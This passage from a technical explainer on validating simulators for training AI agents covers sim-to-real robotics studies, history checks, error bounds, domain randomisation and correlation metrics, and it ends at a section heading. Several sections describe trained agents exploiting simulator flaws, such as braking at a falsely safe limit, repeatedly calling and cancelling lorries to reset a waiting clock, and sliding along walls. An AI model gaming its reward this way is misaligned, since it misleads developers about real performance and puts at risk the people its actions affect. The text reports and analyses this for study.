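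Other evidence favours more realism. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained policies for robot arms in simulation and ran more than 10,000 real trials. More realistic lighting and shadows in the training images raised the real success rate, although the gain was small beyond a medium setting. Realistic physics helped less. The researchers made the physics unrealistic by setting gravity, friction and bounce to extreme values, so they compared plausible physics with wrong physics, whereas Truong and colleagues compared detailed physics with simple physics. Jin's arms also used an ordinary colour camera, while the policies for Spot used a depth camera, for which lighting probably matters less.

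Jin and colleagues also got large gains from varying the simulation. Changing the height of the table between training runs raised the real success rate at pressing a bell from 2.7% to 36.9%, although no simulated table had to match the real one more closely. Changing the background raised it only to 11.5%.

### Reproducing recorded history

A history check compares a simulator's output with past records, preferably held-out ones. If they don't match, the simulator or the records contain an error. But a simulator that passes may still give wrong answers about changes that the records do not contain.

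*Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a loan office where, in the records, every applicant took one day to fill in a form. A language model wrote a simulator of the office, and it reproduced every recorded outcome in four separate runs. However, the simulator read each applicant's form time from the records but ignored it and used one day for everyone. When the researchers tested the case of an applicant who finished the form in one second, the predicted finishing time was a full day late. Other applicants waiting for the same staff could get wrong finishing times too. More records of the same kind would not have revealed the fault, because the form took one day in all of them.

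The researchers built Vouch, a software library that decides, for each what-if question, whether to release the simulator's answer. It first runs a history check, then tests the kind of change in the question. For the loan program, it might add an hour to another applicant's form and check that this applicant's results change and that nothing earlier does. The loan program fails because nothing changes. Software testers call this a metamorphic test. It is useful because the tester needs to know only how two results should be related, not what either should be.

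To measure the benefit, the team used 62 simulators written by two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The simulators covered loan applications, a pharmacy, manufacturing and computer operations. Across 7,056 combinations of simulator and question, the results were as follows:

| Check | Share of questions with a released answer | Wrong answers released |
|---|---|---|
| Each platform's own acceptance check | 90.0% | 277 |
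| History check | 85.1% | 207 |
| Vouch | 80.1% | 5 |

Of the 277 wrong answers, 195 involved a change in how often cases take each route at a decision point. The recorded probabilities never varied, so a program could ignore them and still reproduce the past. In one example, all six loan simulators built on one platform predicted that a case would finish after about 13 hours, as it had in the records. The correct answer under the changed probabilities was more than 57 hours.

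Answering less only partly explains Vouch's low error count, because refusing the same number of answers at random would have left about 246 wrong ones. Tests that were not aimed at the change in the question left 205 wrong answers, hardly better than the history check. However, Vouch also withheld 430 of 6,075 correct answers, about 7%.

The improvement was concentrated in one of the three platforms that the researchers used to generate simulators, which accounted for 202 of the 207 errors that passed the history check. Vouch blocked all 202. On the second platform, both the history check and Vouch released five wrong answers. Simulators from the third, a coding agent, gave no wrong answers even before checking. The figures therefore depend heavily on the typical faults of one platform. Vouch was also no use after the rules changed. When the researchers added one worker to a team, 47% of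 the simulators' answers were wrong, but every simulator failed the history check under the new rules, so Vouch released nothing.

The correct answers in this study came from other simulators, not from a real loan office or pharmacy. For the loan and pharmacy questions, the researchers wrote a reference simulator from a written specification and checked it against a second program written separately from the same specification. The two agreed on all 240 test questions. However, Claude models helped write the reference simulator, the second program and the simulators under test, so a misreading common to all of them would not show up, as the researchers acknowledge. The 277 errors are implementation errors, meaning that a program's answer differed from what the written rules imply.

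### Why an agent needs more than a fit to the past

An agent training in a simulator repeatedly tries actions that nobody took in the recorded situations. Even a simulator that fits the past records perfectly can be wrong about what those actions would do.

Suppose the yard manager has always called in a second crew on busy days and never on quiet ones. These are the average waits:

| | One crew | Two crews |
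|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 10 minutes | 5 minutes (never happened) |
| Busy day | 90 minutes (never happened) | 30 minutes |

A world model that learns only from the number of crews and the waits will predict a 10-minute wait with one crew and a 30-minute wait with two, exactly matching the recorded averages. An agent trained in this model to keep waits short will never call the second crew, so drivers will wait 90 minutes on the next busy day.

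Statisticians write the average wait W on days that happened to have one crew as E[W | crews = 1], which is 10 minutes here. The average wait if somebody sets the number of crews to one, whatever kind of day it is, is E[W | do(crews = 1)]. If half the days are busy, the two kinds of average are:

E[W | crews = 1] = 10 and E[W | crews = 2] = 30

E[W | do(crews = 1)] = (10 + 90)/2 = 50 and E[W | do(crews = 2)] = (5 + 30)/2 = 17.5

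One crew looks better in the records, but adding a second crew shortens the wait on every kind of day. An agent needs the second pair of numbers because it sets the number of crews itself.

Giving the world model data on which days were busy would help only partly. The records contain no busy day with one crew, so the model would have to extrapolate to that case, which is the action-coverage gap again. A simulator with hand-written rules for queues can calculate the missing case if its rules are right. The manager can also fill in the missing combinations by tossing a coin on some days to decide whether to call the second crew. She should keep some of those days for checking the simulator.

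### Comparing one simulator with another

If experiments on the target system are too expensive, developers may compare their simulator with a second one. How much they learn from agreement depends on which errors the two have in common. Write A and B for the two results, s for the error they share, and a and b for the errors that each makes alone:

A = R + s + a

B = R + s + b

A − B = a − b

The shared error s cancels, so the two simulators can agree perfectly however large s is. If a second analyst writes a yard simulator from scratch but also assumes exponential unloading times, both programs will give a wait of 50 minutes while drivers at the real yard wait 75. Their agreement is good evidence that neither program has a serious coding mistake, but it is no evidence that the assumption about unloading times is correct.

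Simulators can share errors if they share a conceptual model, data or software. Habitat and iGibson, the two simulators that Truong and colleagues used, both compute forces with a physics engine called Bullet, so equal success in both would have been little evidence that Bullet's approximations hold in reality. Policies trained in Habitat's detailed simulation of the A1, another four-legged robot, succeeded 49.8% of the time there but only 22.3% of the time in iGibson's. Since the physics engine was the same, the policies must have depended on other details of the set-up. The researchers took the drop as a sign that the policies would not transfer well to a real robot.

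A simulator can also inherit errors from another simulator it is calibrated against. Qian and colleagues tested policies for a wheeled robot in Gazebo, a simulator with more detailed physics, and found that fitting their simpler simulator raised the success rate from 71% to 81%. The motion data used for the fit also came from Gazebo, not from a real robot. The result therefore shows that their method can fit a simple simulator to a more detailed one, but it gives no independent evidence about a real wheeled robot. Their trials on a real Go2 do provide such evidence for that robot.

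Disagreement can be more informative. Whatever the truth is, the two errors must add up to at least the gap between the results:

|A − R| + |B − R| ≥ |A − B|

When two simulators give different answers for the same quantity, at least one must be wrong by at least half the gap. If one yard simulator gives 50 minutes and another, which treats pallets and loose cartons separately, gives 75, at least one is wrong by 12.5 minutes or more. The manager knows this before anyone has visited the yard, but she does not know which simulator is that far off.

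Juhasz and Pfister (2026) ran into this problem in *Does Research-Paper Context Improve LLM-Generated Quadruped Navigation?* They asked Claude Opus 5 to write 16 programs to steer a simulated Go2 back and forth through a maze in which a door closes halfway through. For eight of the programs, they also gave it a research paper on replanning routes. A program succeeded if the robot completed all four trips within three minutes.

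| | Without the paper | With the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator, no physics | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Simulator with detailed physics | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The paper made no clear difference in the simple simulator but seemed to do harm in the detailed one. The second comparison had a p-value of 0.041, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 4% of the time. The p-value accounts for chance variation in the programs the language model wrote, but not for errors in the simulator. The two simulators gave conflicting results for six of the 16 programs, and without a real robot the researchers could not find out which was right. Truong and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that the detailed simulator is the safer choice, even for a robot that has to walk.

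Disagreement also shows where a measurement would be most useful. The two yard simulators agree on how busy the crew is, so measuring that could not show which is better. Their predicted waits differ by only a minute at one lorry an hour but by 25 minutes at five, so an observer with only one day should choose a busy day. Someone with a real Go2 could start by testing the six programs on which the simulators disagreed. The results would show which simulator was right about those six, but both could still be wrong about the other ten.

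## How training an agent makes simulator error matter more

A developer who uses a simulator to choose between designs can tolerate errors in it as long as the best design still scores highest. Training an agent also selects by simulated score, but from far more options, some of which score well only because of an error in the simulator.

### Choosing between fixed designs

Suppose the yard manager has two proposals for shortening the average wait. A faster forklift would cut every unloading time by 15%. Alternatively, suppliers could pack their lorries so that each one takes exactly ten minutes. Write C₁ and C₂ for the simulated waits, R₁ and R₂ for the real ones, and e₁ and e₂ for the simulator's errors. Then

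C₁ − C₂ = (R₁ − R₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

An error common to both proposals cancels. If the program leaves out five minutes that every driver spends at the gate, both waits are five minutes too short and the difference between them is still right. The wrong proposal comes out ahead only if the two errors differ by more than the real waits do, and in the opposite direction. The analyst's assumption about unloading times has that effect here:

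| Proposal | Simulated wait | Real wait | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster forklift | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | −10 |
| Ten minutes for every lorry | 25 minutes | 25 minutes | 0 |

With the forklift, unloading times still vary more than she assumed, so the simulator makes that proposal look better than it is. Under the other proposal, every lorry takes ten minutes, so there is no variation to get wrong and the simulator is accurate. It therefore ranks the forklift first, even though the other proposal is better.

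In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can tell when an error of this sort changes the best choice. Each problem gave four designs for a cluster of graphics processors (GPUs) that answers requests to a language model, and the task was to pick the design with the shortest delays. The researchers used an existing simulator as the reference and made copies of it, each with one of seven planted faults. They then built 29 pairs of problems. The two problems in a pair had different workloads but used the same fault, and the faulty copy ranked the same design best in both. The reference ranked that design best in only one.

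In one pair, a GPU reads a document and the designer must decide where to generate the answer. It can stay on the same GPU, or the system can send the intermediate data over the network to a less busy one. All data leaving a GPU should share one network connection, but the faulty simulator gave every pair of GPUs its own. These are the times, in seconds, within which 95% of requests finished:

| Design | Smaller documents, faulty simulator | Smaller documents, reference | Larger documents, faulty simulator | Larger documents, reference |
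|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the same GPU | 3.47 | 3.47 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Send to the least busy GPU | 2.83 | 3.03 | 1.65 | 2.06 |

The fault does not affect the design that sends nothing. It makes the other design look 0.2 seconds too fast with smaller documents, which does not change the ranking, and 0.4 seconds too fast with larger ones, which reverses it.

Thirteen language models attempted each problem three times. They could read the simulator's code and a specification of the system. After giving a first answer, they had to review their choice and name any important limitations. Always choosing the option the faulty simulator ranked highest would have been right half the time. With that simulator, GPT-6 Astra was right 95% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 86%, while the other eleven models scored between 49% and 67%. With the reference simulator, every model scored at least 90%.

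According to another language model that classified the answers, 1,238 of them identified the planted fault, but 319 of those still chose the wrong design. In 190 cases the model kept the design the simulator ranked first when it should have switched, and in 102 it switched when that design was in fact the best. With the smaller documents in the example above, GPT-6.1 Sol calculated that the shared connection would raise the time to about 3.03 seconds, saw that this was still less than 3.47 seconds, and kept the design. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the same fault, wrote of "severe contention" without estimating the delay, and switched to the slower design.

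When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol to check the simulator's code against the specification, it found the fault more often. It then got 59 of the 87 problems right where it should have switched, up from 34, but only 60 where it should not have, down from 76. The instruction itself may have hinted that something was wrong. The right answers came from the reference simulator, not from real GPUs, so *SIRIS* measures how well models reason about a known difference between two programs. A developer working with a real system has no reference simulator to reveal the difference.

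The designers of these systems also hadn't tuned them to the faulty simulator. Hwang and colleagues point out that an automated search that selects designs by their simulated scores may favour those that exploit the simulator's limitations. Reinforcement learning is this kind of search.

### How small errors accumulate over many steps

An agent makes a long series of decisions, and an error at one step changes the situation it faces at the next. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how much harm this can do. It concerns a policy's value, the average discounted total reward that the policy earns. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, no value can exceed

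1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

Suppose the simulator computes rewards correctly but gets the probabilities of the next state slightly wrong. The error is at most ε in total variation if, for every state and action, the simulated probability of any event at the next step is within ε of the real one. With ε = 0.001, an event with a real probability of 5% has a simulated probability between 4.9% and 5.1%.

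Write V for the policy's real value from a given state and V̂ for its simulated value, P for averaging over the real next states and P̂ for averaging over the simulated ones. The value of a state is the immediate reward r plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

V = r + γPV

V̂ = r + γP̂V̂

Subtracting one from the other gives

V − V̂ = γ(P − P̂)V + γP̂(V − V̂)

The first term on the right is the effect of one wrong step. At worst, the simulator shifts a probability of ε from the best possible state to the worst, and their values differ by at most 1/(1 − γ). The term is therefore no larger than γε/(1 − γ). The second term is the same difference in value one step later. If D is the largest difference from any starting state, this term is at most γD, so

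D ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γD

and therefore

D ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 9.9 out of a possible 100, so an error of one in a thousand per step can remove almost a tenth of the possible total. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because the simulator can go wrong at any of roughly a hundred steps that matter, and the other because each wrong step can spoil all later rewards.

The derivation overstates the damage slightly, because a policy that has already ended up in the worst state cannot fall into it again. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replaced the limit with the lowest one that is always valid. For correct rewards, it is

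1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

which gives 9.0 instead of 9.9. The improvement matters more for larger errors. At ε = 0.02 the original formula gives 198, which is useless when no value exceeds 100, and the new one gives 66.

Lobel and Parr also constructed a case that reaches their limit. In one version, a walking robot earns one point for every step it stays upright. It never falls in the simulator, but in reality it falls with a probability of 0.001 at each step and can't get up again, so its value is 91 instead of 100. The loss is this large only if the error always pushes towards the worst state and the robot can't recover. Most errors do less harm. If the simulated robot drifts a centimetre too far to the left, the policy can correct its course at the next step. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) note that a policy can transfer well from an inexact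 simulator if it is robust to the differences.

The lemma compares one policy in two environments. A developer who trains an agent also wants to know how much worse it will do in reality than the best possible policy. Lobel and Parr show that the limit on this gap is twice as large, because the simulator may underestimate the best policy's performance and overestimate that of the policy that training selects, each by up to 9.0 points.

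These limits cover the transitions and, with an additional term, the rewards. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) lists two further problems: the agent may observe something different in reality than in the simulator, or its actions may have different effects.

A larger practical obstacle is that ε has to hold for every action in every state. Because of the action-coverage gap, an ε measured on an existing controller's data gives no guarantee about a newly trained policy that behaves differently.

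### Why the best simulated score is usually too high

Even if a simulator is equally likely to overestimate and underestimate each policy's score, on average it will overestimate the score of the policy that does best in simulation. Suppose two policies would each score 50 in the target system, and the simulator independently adds or subtracts 5 points for each with equal probability. The higher simulated score is 55 unless both errors are negative, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages 52.5. With ten policies, the highest simulated score is nearly always 55, so a developer who picks the top scorer will usually expect 55 in the target system but get 50.

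In symbols, if Ĵ(θ) is the simulated score of the policy with settings θ, and E averages over the simulator's possible errors, then

E[max Ĵ(θ)] ≥ max E[Ĵ(θ)]

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the difference between the two sides the simulation optimisation bias. They study simulators whose physical parameters are uncertain, so the developer draws several sets of parameters at random and trains one policy to do well across all of them. In their example, a person strapped into a catapult on either Mars or Venus wants to fly as low as possible, but must set the spring without knowing which planet it is. The best setting for 30 random draws of the planet gave an average simulated height about 0.9 metres lower than any setting can achieve on average across the true mix of planets. More draws reduced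 the bias.

Retesting the winner in the simulator with new random events removes any luck that the original events added to its score. It does not remove the bias from a wrong friction value or a missing force, because every run contains the same error. This bias overrates the winner only on average, when the simulator's errors cancel out over many policies or parameter draws. A simulator that generally scores policies too low can underrate even the winner. Truong and colleagues' policies for Spot, for example, reached their goals far more often in a real lobby than in iGibson.

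### Braking as late as possible

A car approaches an obstacle at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. Under full braking its stopping distance is

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed, g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the friction between tyres and road. The simulator uses 0.8 for μ, but on the real road it is 0.6. The car can therefore stop in 25.5 metres in the simulator and needs 34.0 in reality.

The car's existing controller is cautious. It starts braking 40 metres from the obstacle and slows the car at a steady 5.2 m/s², stopping it after 38.5 metres. The tyres allow braking of up to 7.8 m/s² in the simulator but only 5.9 m/s² on the road. Since the controller never reaches either limit, the simulated car and the real one slow down identically. Engineers who validated the simulator with this controller would find that speeds, distances and stopping times all matched, however many runs they compared.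 An emergency stop on a test track would have shown the error immediately.

The developers then train an agent in the simulator and reward it for keeping its speed up as long as possible without hitting the obstacle. It learns to brake fully 26 metres from the obstacle. In the simulator it stops half a metre short, but on the real road it is still moving at 9.7 m/s, about 35 km/h, when it reaches the obstacle.

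Any policy that brakes fully at between 25.5 and 34 metres passes in the simulator and fails on the road. If the developers had picked a braking point at random between 25.5 and 60 metres, it would have fallen below 34 metres about one time in four. Training always leads to a braking point in the failing range, because the latest point that works in the simulator earns the highest reward. The friction error was in the simulator from the start, but it did no harm until training taught the agent to brake at the limit.

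Swapping the two values would make the error much less dangerous. With a friction of 0.6 in the simulator and 0.8 on the road, the agent would brake at about 34 metres and stop with more than eight metres to spare, which is slower than necessary but safe. Training steers the agent most strongly towards errors that make a high-reward action look safe or lightly penalised, so the average error over all actions is a poor measure of the risk.

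The agent has left the range of conditions under which the simulator was tested against the real system. Only the braking was new, and the speed, road and car were the same as before. A list of tested conditions that includes the weather and the speed limit but not the controller's behaviour would not show the change.

### Exploiting a coding error or a simplification

Aljalbout and colleagues write that policies can do very well in simulation "simply by abusing modeling inaccuracies and simulator-specific corner cases". This requires no intent, because the training algorithm raises the score in any way the program allows. To prevent such abuse, developers have to know whether the fault is in the code or in the conceptual model.

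Suppose the agent in the yard can call a lorry to the dock and cancel the call. In the conceptual model, a lorry's waiting time runs until the crew starts on it, but the programmer has written code that resets the clock to zero at every call. An agent that loses a point for each minute of waiting could learn to call and cancel each lorry repeatedly, which would earn it an excellent score while the drivers waited all day. A unit test that calls a lorry, cancels the call and checks the clock would expose this implementation error without anyone visiting the yard.

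Now suppose the clock works, but the analyst assumed that swapping lorries at the dock takes no time. That was reasonable as long as the crew finished each lorry before starting the next, because she could count the manoeuvring as part of the unloading. But an agent that can interrupt the crew could learn to pull out a half-emptied lorry of loose cartons whenever a quick load of pallets arrives. This shortens the average wait in the simulator, but in the real yard every swap takes several minutes, so the crew would spend much of the day waiting for lorries to move. Verification will not find a fault, because the code computes the conceptual model exactly. A well-known simplification of this type in robot navigation simulators lets a robot that hits a wall slide along it.

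An agent can also exploit errors from numerical approximation. Simulating a frictionless spring with Euler's method adds energy at every step, multiplying the total by 1 + ω²h², where ω is the speed of the oscillation and h is the step. With a step of 0.01 seconds and ω = 2 per second, the energy grows by only 4% in a second, which a developer might well accept. With ω = 10, it grows 2.7 times. An agent that controls the stiffness of a robot's legs could discover that stiff legs jump higher and higher using the energy the simulator wrongly adds. Even if the developer checked the step size carefully with slow movements, Roy's advice to repeat solution verification for runs that differ significantly applies to every newly trained policy.

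To find out which type of fault an agent has exploited, developers can replay its actions with a much smaller time step, or in a second program written from the same conceptual model. If the advantage disappears, it came from the implementation. If it remains, the agent may have found a flaw in the conceptual model or a strategy that also works in the target system, and only evidence from that system can show which. Interrupting the crew, for example, might help in a yard where swaps take ten seconds.

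Hwang and colleagues planted faults of both types. One was a coding mistake that swapped two coordinates in a table of costs. Another left out a shared connection, which resembles a simplification that developers make on purpose. The researchers list a real example, ASTRA-sim 2.0, a simulator whose simpler network model leaves out congestion.

Coding mistakes and simplifications also need different remedies. Developers correct a coding mistake and then retrain the agent, since the old policy may depend on the mistake. For a simplification, they can add the missing detail, penalise the agent for the action that exploits it, or forbid the action. The yard's analyst could add a five-minute penalty to every swap without simulating how a lorry reverses. In both cases, the retrained agent may find another fault that had earned less reward than the first, so the developers have to inspect its behaviour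 again.

### Training across many simulators

Developers often cannot measure a parameter such as friction exactly. With domain randomisation, they draw it at random for each training run, so that the agent cannot rely on one particular value. In the notation of Muratore and colleagues, ξ stands for the parameters and the agent maximises the average score

J(θ) = E[J(θ, ξ)]

They tested this on two laboratory machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre and one that moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Policies trained with a single set of parameters solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they failed in all but two of the ball trials (40 per policy) and in every pole trial (ten per policy). Policies trained with randomised parameters succeeded in most cases, without any training on the real machines.

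Their method also estimates how much a policy depends on the parameters it happened to train with. It trains a candidate on one random sample of simulators, trains rival policies on fresh samples, and measures how much each rival outperforms the candidate on the rival's own simulators. If the gap is too large, it starts again with more simulators. Most of the computing time goes into training rivals that are used only for comparison, but they give the developer an approximate upper limit on the candidate's shortfall, provided the real machine's parameters come from the same distribution as the simulated ones.

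An agent that learns to maximise its average score can still crash on some roads. Suppose the braking agent trains with friction drawn evenly between 0.5 and 0.9 and can't tell which value it has. It scores 45 minus the distance in metres from the obstacle at which it starts braking, or zero if it hits the obstacle. Braking at 41 metres would be safe on every simulated road and earn about 4 points. Braking at 32 metres earns 13 points when the car stops in time, but the car hits the obstacle on about 35% of the roads, so the average is 8.5. The agent therefore learns to brake at 32 metres and hits the obstacle on the real road, even though the true friction of 0.6 was well inside the training range.

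Subtracting 30 points for a collision makes 41 metres the best choice, so the outcome depends on the reward as well as the range. Another option is to train for the hard cases. EPOpt, one of the methods Muratore and colleagues used for comparison, gives extra weight to the simulators in which the agent scores worst. In their tests, it did somewhat worse under normal conditions but better under difficult ones such as low friction.

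The real value can also lie outside the range. If the developers had drawn friction between 0.7 and 0.9, a policy that brakes at 30 metres would stop on every simulated road and still fail on the real one. The mathematical guarantees usually exclude this case. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that under certain conditions the loss from training this way grows more slowly than the length of the task, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) explicitly assumes that the real environment is one of the simulated ones, which is close to what validation is supposed to establish.

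Randomising parameters does not help if the simulator has no parameter for the missing effect. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators rarely model a robot's battery, whose voltage falls under heavy load and depends on its temperature and age. A robot that has just jumped has less power for the next jump. Varying the motor strength between training runs does not reproduce this, because within each run the strength stays the same whatever the robot has just done. *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (2026) treats such omissions as a different problem from wrong parameters. If a simulator leaves out part of the state, what happens next may depend on the robot's history as well as on the state the simulator does represent, so correcting the simulator requires that history.

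A very wide range avoids some of these failures but makes the agent too cautious. A car trained for both ice and dry asphalt that couldn't tell them apart would have to start braking hundreds of metres away. Developers can use real trials to choose the range. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) proposes training a policy for each candidate range and keeping the range whose policy does best in reality. In *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020), Muratore, Eilers and colleagues adjust the range using only the real scores, without matching the simulator's movements to recorded ones. They note that matching can fail because a policy may not excite the system enough to reveal its parameters. The cautious braking controller is an extreme case, because its recordings fit any friction above 0.53.

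Trials that developers use to choose the range count as calibration data, so they need separate ones to test the final policy.

### Actions that nobody has tried

A simulator can also go out of date while the policy stays the same, and the policy's own records may not show it. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for an operator with many similar units, such as shops or vending machines. An earlier version, *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist* (2026), extended the simulation lemma by splitting the error in value into a part that randomised experiments can identify and a part that no further interaction can reduce.

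The later version distinguishes combinations of state and action that the current policy visits from those it does not. A shop that orders 20 loaves a day and always sells out learns that it can sell 20, but not whether it could sell 30. If demand rises, the shop's sales stay at 20, and its simulator, though recalibrated every week with new sales figures, still predicts the old demand for the other ten loaves. Parikh and colleagues call this lock-in.

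The loss grows quickly if the change continues. Suppose the larger order starts out as profitable as the smaller one, and its advantage then grows by £1 each week. The shop loses £1 in the first week, £2 in the second and so on, for a total of £1,275 after 50 weeks and £5,050 after 100, so doubling the time roughly quadruples the loss. Parikh and colleagues prove that, when the change affects only an action the policy never takes, the loss grows with the square of the time over a long enough period, and recalibrating more often on the policy's own data does not help.

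Lock-in depends on the type of simulator as well as on the data. It happens when the simulator stores a separate estimate for each combination of state and action, because the estimate for an untried combination never changes. A simulator built on a formula can use data from one state to predict results in others. For example, one emergency stop from 10 m/s gives the friction, and the stopping-distance formula then predicts the result at 20 m/s, provided that the formula holds at both speeds. With either type of simulator, gentle braking gives no information about the friction limit.

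The operator can learn about an untried action by taking it, but this costs money if the action is worse. Parikh and colleagues compare exploration, in which any unit may depart from the policy at any time, with experiments, in which the operator chooses a sample of units and a period in advance and assigns actions at random. The operator can use the simulator to estimate an experiment's cost beforehand and reject any that exceeds a budget. Exploration has no such limit and could bankrupt the operator. If the simulator is wrong about the tested actions, an experiment may cost more than estimated, by an amount that depends on the size of the error.

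If the real system hasn't changed since the simulator was calibrated, experimenting with other actions cannot improve on the policy that is best in the simulator. If the system has changed but is now stable, recalibrating on the policy's own records is enough, provided those records show which action is now best. Experiments can do better when the records don't show this, or when the system is still changing and recalibration lags behind. The researchers checked their results in a simulated fleet of vending machines. No strategy beat the original policy by more than a few per cent when stocking mistakes were cheap. Experiments did best in most cases where mistakes were expensive and demand had shifted at many machines.

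The proofs assume that the simulator matched the past exactly and became wrong only because conditions changed. Most simulators contain errors from the start, so unchanged conditions do not justify skipping real tests. The analysis also assumes that one unit's actions do not affect another, which is false if two shops serve the same customers. The distinction between visited and unvisited combinations does not depend on these assumptions. It also applies to the braking agent, although in that case the road stayed the same and the policy changed.

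The missing experiment for the car is a few emergency stops on a closed track. Suppose the engineers run them, measure a friction of 0.62 instead of the true 0.60, and retrain the agent with the new value. The agent learns to brake 32.9 metres from the obstacle, the shortest distance that works in the corrected simulator, and the real car hits the obstacle at 3.6 m/s. A 3% error in friction, or even a 30% one, would not have mattered for the cautious controller. An agent trained to brake as late as possible needs either a more accurate simulator than the controller it replaces or an explicit safety margin. The engineers also have to test the new policy on the track, because none of their earlier recordings include this kind of braking.

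## Robots tested in both simulation and reality

The car's engineers had one new policy to test on the track, but robotics researchers often test several at once. They set up matching tasks in a simulator and a real room and run every policy in both. In this paired design, each policy gets two scores, usually its success rates in simulation and on the robot.

### Correlation and ranking errors

The usual summary of such a comparison is the Pearson correlation. Write Sᵢ for the simulated score of policy i, Rᵢ for its real score, and S̄ and R̄ for the averages over all policies. Then

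r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √(Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² · Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²)

The result is 1 if the plotted policies lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and near 0 if the scores have no linear relationship.

Simulated and real scores can be perfectly correlated and still differ widely. Suppose three policies succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in simulation, but 50%, 40% and 30% of the time on the robot. Each set of scores differs from its own average by 10, 0 and −10 points, so r = 200/√(200 · 200) = 1, although the simulator overstates every policy's success rate by 40 points. A developer who only wants the best of the three can rely on this simulator. If she instead deploys any policy that succeeds at least 70% of the time in simulation, she will deploy all three, although none reaches 70% on the robot.

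Pearson correlation has other weaknesses, according to Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. It penalises a simulator that ranks every policy correctly if the relationship is curved, and it is unstable when all the policies do about equally well on the robot. They therefore proposed a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). If the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, their rank violation is the difference between their real scores, |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|. Otherwise it is zero. MMRV takes the largest violation for each policy and averages over all N policies:

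MMRV = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

If the simulator swapped the first two policies in the example, the largest violations would be 10, 10 and 0 points, and MMRV would be 0.067. If it reversed all three, the violations would be 20, 10 and 20 points, and MMRV would be 0.167. Lower is better, but a score of zero shows only that the simulator ranks the policies correctly, so the simulator that overstates every policy by 40 points still scores zero.

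### Agents that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, an influential early study of this kind, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) investigated whether the winner of a contest held in a simulator would also win on a robot. They used Habitat, the simulator from a 2019 competition for navigation agents. In their version of the task, the agent receives the coordinates of a goal in an unfamiliar place and can turn 30 degrees, move forward 25 centimetres or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal.

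The researchers arranged cardboard obstacles in a laboratory room in three layouts and scanned each one to build a replica in Habitat. They then tested nine policies that differed in their sensors and training settings, all trained in Habitat on scans of other buildings. Each policy drove five routes in each layout, three times in the replica and three times on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. That made 405 runs in simulation and 405 in reality, and the real runs took about 40 hours.

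The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but success rates on the robot varied widely. An efficiency score that also penalises detours had a higher correlation, 0.60, but the simulator still ranked nine of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order.

Part of the problem was how Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that drove into a wall slid along it, and the policies had learned to cut corners this way. On the real robot, bump sensors force a stop on contact. The scoring also exaggerated the benefit of sliding because it measured the distance covered in each step as a straight line, so a robot that slid around an obstacle got the same score as one that had driven straight through it.

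Kadian and colleagues then retested the nine policies in the replica without retraining them. They tried sliding on and off, each with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements, and compared the new simulated scores with the real ones they already had. Switching off both sliding and random errors gave the best match:

| | Original settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
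| Correlation of efficiency scores | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs in the wrong order, by efficiency | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

The average gap between a policy's simulated and real efficiency scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, also fell from 14 points under the original settings to 5 points under the best ones.

However, the 0.844 is a result of calibration. The researchers picked the best of 22 settings using the same nine policies and real runs they used to calculate the correlation, so they had no held-out data. The best setting also has no random movement errors, which is odd because real robots never move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of those errors, which came from another team's measurements, may not have matched the conditions in the room.

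The experiment also does not show how much sliding harmed the policies, because the three trained with sliding also trained without movement errors, while the other six trained with movement errors and without sliding. Among the policies that used only a colour camera, the one trained with sliding was the most efficient on the real robot, scoring 61 compared with 33 and 44 for the others. However, *Out of the Box* (2021) reports that other agents trained in Habitat also learned to slide, and tended to get stuck when they tried it on a real LoCoBot.

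Tests of the code would probably not have flagged the sliding, because it was a deliberate part of the conceptual model. Several other simulators and game engines also include it because it makes movement smoother for human players. A check that no route was shorter than the shortest possible one might have exposed the flaw in the scoring. But somebody had to know what the real robot does at a wall to find out that sliding itself was wrong.

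### Testing real-world policies in a simulator

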